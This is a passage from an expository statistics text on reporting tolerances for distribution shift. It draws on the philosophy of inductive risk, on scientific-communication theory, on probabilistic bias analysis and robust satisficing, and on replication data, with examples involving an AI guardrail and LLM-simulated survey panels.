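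The parameter Γ also limits the largest gap for any profile, which can be much larger than the overall gap. Tigre and Souto compared real and simulated answers from a 2016 American election survey that asked people to rate the political parties from 0 to 100. An older language model, Falcon-40B, rated the Democratic Party 18.7 points too low on average when it simulated Democrats and 3 points too high when it simulated Republicans. Γ would have to be at least 18.7 to cover both groups. In another data set, which paired 2,058 Americans with simulated versions of themselves, the simulated purchase rate for groceries was 43.1% and the real one 44.1%, but the gap may well have been larger than one point for some kinds of shopper.

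To choose the largest plausible Γ, Tigre and Souto suggest using the size of the covariate shift as a guide, since in past studies it has tended to be related to the shift that Γ bounds. They warn that this relation may not hold for language models. In their own election data, there was no covariate shift because the simulated respondents had the same recorded profiles as the real ones, but the model's estimate for the Democrats was still off by 18.7 points.

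## Who judges whether a violation is large

The marketing manager in Tigre and Souto's example has to decide whether a simulated panel could be wrong by three percentage points, while the analyst who reports the tolerance can leave that question open. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether scientists can divide the work this way.

### Vaccine for children and for monkeys

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand stronger evidence that a toxic ingredient in a drug is below the lethal dose than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

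Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued from this that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence may be good enough for a veterinarian who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a physician who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe has decided for both of them. Applying the physician's standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is stricter than the veterinarian needs. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report the probability that the batch is safe and let each user decide.

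Reporting a tolerance follows part of Jeffrey's advice. An analyst who certifies the guardrail at a fixed radius of 1.5 has judged for every reader that 1.5 is large enough, while one who reports a tolerance of 1.7 leaves that judgment to readers. But a tolerance is not a probability, which is what Jeffrey wanted scientists to report.

### One report for many readers

Andrews and Shapiro (2022), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, give a formal argument for leaving decisions to readers. In their model, an analyst sees the data and publishes a report. Readers see only the report. They start from different beliefs, update them, and choose whatever decision then looks best. For a reader a, the expected loss from a reporting rule c is

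$$R^*_a(c) = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\inf_d \mathbb{E}_a\big[L(d,\theta)\mid c(X)\big]\Big],$$

where X is the data, θ the unknown truth and L(d, θ) the loss from decision d. In the classical theory of statistics, the report is itself the decision, so everyone has to live with the analyst's choice.

The best estimate to report can depend on whether it serves as the final answer or as evidence for readers. In one small trial, children who received a deworming drug gained 0.9 kg on average and children who received a placebo gained 1.0 kg, so the estimated effect was −0.1 kg. Suppose everyone agrees that deworming cannot reduce weight gain. Zero would then be a better final answer, because it must be closer to the truth. But readers learn more from −0.1 kg, since a lower estimate is stronger evidence that the benefit is small, and they can change it to zero themselves. The researchers published the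 averages unchanged.

Andrews and Shapiro prove that if readers can work out report B from report A, then A is at least as good as B for all of them, whatever they believe. Reporting a tolerance is therefore at least as good as reporting whether a claim holds at one radius. Someone who knows that the guardrail's tolerance is 1.7 can tell that the claim "error below 5%" holds at radius 1.5 and fails at radius 2, while someone who knows only that it holds at 1.5 cannot tell whether it holds at 1.6.

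For a simple error rate, readers can also work out the tolerance for a different limit. Dividing the 5% limit by the tolerance of 1.7 gives the upper bound of 2.9%, so a customer who accepts 10% errors can divide 10% by 2.9% to get a tolerance of 3.4. Readers could not do this for the two scheduling programs, whose worst cases differ although their tolerances are equal.

The theorem assumes that readers make perfect use of whatever they receive. Most researchers in Blum's review did not compare their E-values with the confounding they should have expected, so a finer report may not help them much.

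Another of Andrews and Shapiro's examples shows how readers can use their own beliefs about a bias to correct an estimate. An analyst combines two sources of data, one of which may be biased. Suppose each reader is sure how large the bias is, but readers disagree with one another. The analyst should then use the doubtful source as if it were unbiased, because each reader can subtract the bias they believe in, provided they know how much weight the source received. If readers had to accept the estimate without correcting it, the analyst should give the source less weight the more they disagreed.

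The advice changes if some readers are torn between the opposing views and the analyst wants to protect whichever reader would do worst. Ignoring the doubtful source is then an optimal choice, even though readers can still decide for themselves. This suggests that a tolerance is most useful to people with firm opinions about the violation, even opposing ones, and much less useful to people who have no idea how large it might be.

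### What the analyst has already decided

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that reporting that a probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to his view. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that neither Rudner's later defenders nor an objection by the philosopher Isaac Levi has refuted Jeffrey. Levi held that deciding how to act requires value judgments but deciding what to believe does not.

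Anyone who calculates a tolerance has to make choices that affect readers. One is the confidence level, which Rudner used as an example of a value judgment in statistics. He quoted a textbook that listed three commonly used error rates (5%, 1% and 0.3%) and said that none had a rigid theoretical justification. The analyst also chooses how to measure distance, which recorded variables to condition on, what counts as failure and which benchmark to offer.

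The sepsis classifier shows how much two of these choices can matter. It misclassified 38 of 1,000 test patients, and the claim is that its error rate will stay below 10% at the second hospital, where older patients are three times as common. Suppose a reader there believes that differences other than age change each density ratio by at most a factor of 1.1. If the analyst caps the whole shift, this reader has to allow for a ratio of 3.3 (3 × 1.1), but if the analyst reweights the test patients by age and caps only the remaining shift, the reader has to allow for a ratio of 1.1.

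| Confidence level | Tolerance for the whole shift (reader needs 3.3) | Tolerance after reweighting by age (reader needs 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1.8 | None |

Only one of these six approximate tolerances satisfies the reader. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the reweighted error rate is already about 10%, which leaves no room for hidden differences. The reader's opinion of the two hospitals is the same throughout the table, so only the analyst's choices determine whether the claim passes.

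The analyst could let readers make both choices by publishing four numbers: 22 errors among 200 older patients and 16 among 800 younger ones. Anyone could then recalculate the table. But a reader who worries about kidney disease would also need the counts for patients with and without it. Hospitals can rarely publish complete records, so the analyst has to guess what readers will doubt.

Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020), in *Transparency in Structural Research*, propose a measure of how well a report serves a sceptical reader. If c is the quantity of interest, S the report and D the full data, the report's transparency for reader r is

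$$T_r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r(c) - \mathbb{E}_r[\mathrm{Var}_r(c\mid S)]}{\mathrm{Var}_r(c) - \mathbb{E}_r[\mathrm{Var}_r(c\mid D)]}.$$

Transparency is the reduction in the reader's uncertainty from reading the report, divided by the reduction from analysing the data. If the reader's variance is 4 at the start, 2 after reading the report and 1 after analysing the data, transparency is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or two thirds.

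A report can be much less transparent if it omits the instrument's effect on the treatment, because readers then can't work out how much a suspected violation matters. Suppose an analyst uses an insurance lottery as an instrument and estimates that insurance leads to three extra doctor visits a year. A reader suspects that winning the lottery adds half a visit by itself, perhaps because it reminds people to see a doctor. To correct the estimate, the reader has to divide that half by the effect of winning on the share of people insured, then subtract the result from three. If winning raises the share by 50 percentage points, the corrected effect is two visits. If it raises the share by 25 points, the corrected effect is one visit.

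Andrews and colleagues also suggest that researchers who reach an important qualitative conclusion describe what data would have led them to a different one. Tamer (2020), in *Discussion on "Transparency in Structural Research"*, recommends that researchers anticipate which assumption will worry readers most and report an interval that remains valid without it.

Tamer's example is a model of trade between countries. Under the usual assumption that the random errors have the same spread for every pair of countries, the estimate for a variable describing legal systems was 0.358, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.715. When the spread could vary with distance, the sign reversed, and the interval ran from −0.242 to −0.009. A sensitivity analysis of a different assumption could have missed this reversal.

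Even choosing the unit for reporting a violation requires judgment. Hait (2026), in *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability*, proposes scaling violations so that 1 represents one plausible departure from the model, which makes any tolerance above 1 reassuring. This number is easy to read because the analyst has already decided what is plausible. Hait wants researchers to state the scale, the permitted violations and the point of failure as part of the scientific claim, so that readers can at least dispute them.

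### Putting a probability on the violation

Hait also warns that a tolerance does not measure how likely an adverse change is. Two guardrails can both have a tolerance of 2.5 even if one handles routine questions from a company's own staff and the other is about to launch in a new country. A reader who has never seen how either kind of traffic changes may have no basis for judging which guardrail is more likely to face an adverse change.

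Epidemiologists use probabilistic bias analysis to account for how likely violations of different sizes are. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for the sensitivity parameter, draws a random value from it, corrects the result for a bias of that size, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then reports the range of corrected results, or the share of draws in which the conclusion fails.

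The company's guardrail has an observed error rate of 2% and a limit of 5%, so the claim fails if errors become more common in deployment by a factor of more than 2.5. Suppose the analyst thinks the logarithm of this factor follows a normal distribution centred on zero, which means no change, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The factor then has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.46 and 2.2. After also allowing for chance variation in the 20 observed errors, the probability of exceeding the limit is about 2.3%.

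Jeffrey wanted this kind of number because a user can combine it with the costs of a mistake. If deploying the guardrail saves $5,000 and exceeding the limit costs $100,000, deployment is worthwhile as long as the probability of exceeding the limit is below 5%. The probability here is 2.3%, so the company should deploy the guardrail.

But the probability depends heavily on a distribution that the company cannot check against its test data. With a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the probability is 7.6%, and the company should not deploy. With the original standard deviation but a curve centred on a factor of 1.5, it is about 13%. A larger test would reduce the uncertainty about the error rate but not about the shift. Readers who disagree with the distribution cannot correct a figure of 2.3% on its own, but they could combine the error rate and the limit with their own distribution.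 It therefore makes sense to report the tolerance alongside the probability.

### A radius fixed in advance

Fixing a radius in advance means the reader doesn't have to judge either the tolerance or the probabilities. A regulator might require every medical classifier to keep its error rate below a set limit at a radius of 2. Manufacturers could not then argue afterwards that a tolerance of 1.6 was large enough, and buyers could compare products. But the guideline on missing data, which regulators and drug companies wrote, sets no such threshold.

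Part of the difficulty, as in Jeffrey's example, is that the right radius depends on how the classifier is used. A radius of 2 may be too strict for a classifier that only reorders a list of routine appointments and too lenient for one that decides who gets intensive care. Separate radii for different uses would help, but the regulator would then have to justify each one.

Jeffrey also objected to basing decisions on the worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the rule with the smallest maximum expected loss. He had shown that, under weak conditions, this amounts to maximising expected value under the least favourable beliefs. Jeffrey thought this assumed that nature is very sensitive to human likes and dislikes. People who lose different amounts from the same mistake would each have to believe that the world is arranged to hurt them in particular.

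Jeffrey conceded that extreme caution is sometimes sensible but said there was no account of when. It seems clearly sensible against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. People who try to get past a guardrail search for the messages it handles worst. The worst case within a radius is therefore a realistic description of their aim, although they are also the people least likely to stay within that radius.

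### Knowing the size of a shift or its direction

Robust satisficing starts from a target, an acceptable average loss τ, and looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] \le \tau + k\, d(Q,P)$$

for every distribution Q, where d(Q, P) is its distance from the test distribution P. If τ is 100 and k is 4, a shift of size 5 can raise the average loss to at most 120, and a shift of size 10 to at most 140. Unlike a guarantee with a fixed radius, this one never stops applying, but it becomes weaker as the shift grows.

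Li and colleagues compare the two approaches when the user has some information about the shift. Their upper bounds on the extra loss in deployment each include a term that depends on the shift. With a fixed radius, this term is the sensitivity of the loss times the part of the shift beyond the radius. With robust satisficing, it is k times the whole shift. The table gives an example with a sensitivity of 10, a radius of 3 and k equal to 4.

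| Actual size of the shift | No protection | Fixed radius | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 40 |

A user who correctly expected a shift of 3 does better with the fixed radius, while one who badly underestimated the shift does better with robust satisficing. Caution also has a drawback under each method, which the table does not show.

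Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the two kinds of partial information they study. A fixed radius works better when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can work better when the user knows the direction but has greatly underestimated the size.

They test this on a network of stores that must order stock before demand is known and can later transfer goods or place emergency orders. Demand rises, as the planner expects, but by an uncertain amount. When ordering early is cheap, robust satisficing costs less in total if the planner has greatly underestimated the rise. The advantage shrinks as early orders become more expensive, and it reverses if the planner has overestimated the rise.

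The choice between a radius and a target therefore depends partly on which mistake the user is more likely to make. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for some convex problems, the user can pick the radius and the target so that both methods recommend the same decision.

### How large real shifts have been

Past studies can give readers an idea of how large a shift to expect. *Beyond Reweighting* uses two projects, Pipeline and Many Labs 1, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Together they include 680 studies covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Pipeline's organisers invited laboratories where they expected the original findings to hold, while any laboratory could volunteer for Many Labs 1. Because the result at every site is known, one can predict a site's result using only its participants' recorded traits and the data from another site, then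 check the prediction against the actual result.

Intervals adjusted for recorded traits, such as age, gender and income, contained the second site's result less than the intended 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the shift. The same paper mentions a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in recorded traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

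However, the size of the covariate shift did help to predict the size of the conditional shift. The paper measures covariate shift by how far the average of each trait moves, in standard deviations:

$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\text{change in the average of trait } \ell}{\text{standard deviation of trait } \ell}\right)^2}.$$

It measures conditional shift by dividing the error that remains in the predicted effect after adjustment by the standard deviation of the individual variation that the traits do not explain. In both projects, the second number was usually smaller than the first.

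If average age differs between two sites by 0.3 standard deviations and average income by 0.1, then t_X is 0.22. If the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, the adjusted effect could be wrong by about 2.2 points in either direction. An adjusted effect of 6 points would then have an interval from 3.8 to 8.2. Intervals of this kind contained the second site's result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals based on a Kullback-Leibler radius were also reliable but much wider, even though the researchers had used data to set the radius.

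The effect of 6 points has a tolerance of 2.7, meaning it reaches zero only if the conditional shift is 2.7 times as large as the covariate shift. In these projects the ratio was usually below 1, though that is not a strict limit. For readers who want a limit at a chosen confidence level, the paper suggests treating the ratio as a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.75, which puts the 95% limit near 1.5, still well below 2.7. Unlike benchmarking within a single study, this comparison uses sites where researchers could observe the conditional shift.

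The paper attributes the differences between sites to many small, unrelated accidents. If these accidents change the frequency of every kind of person at random, they should affect unrecorded traits about as much as recorded ones. They cannot affect who receives the treatment, because the experimenters assign it at random. This makes the conditional shift somewhat smaller than the covariate shift when both are in standard units.

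The explanation also indicates where the pattern should fail. The paper excludes cases where the method of recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged adults, and cases where someone causes the shift on purpose. The pattern would therefore not help against people attacking a guardrail. It also depends on the measures, since under alternatives without the same scaling it either disappeared or led to much wider intervals. And because the measures concern averages, a ratio of 1 does not imply a cap on density ratios such as the guardrail's 2.5.

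Simulated survey panels are a particularly poor fit, because their answers can be far off even when the recorded traits match exactly, as they did for the simulated Democrats. Tigre and Souto also cite a study in which the language model GPT-3.5 overestimated how much people would pay for a laptop's built-in projector by a factor of about three. In another study they cite, simulated answers came within about four percentage points of the real ones on a familiar polling question but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration.
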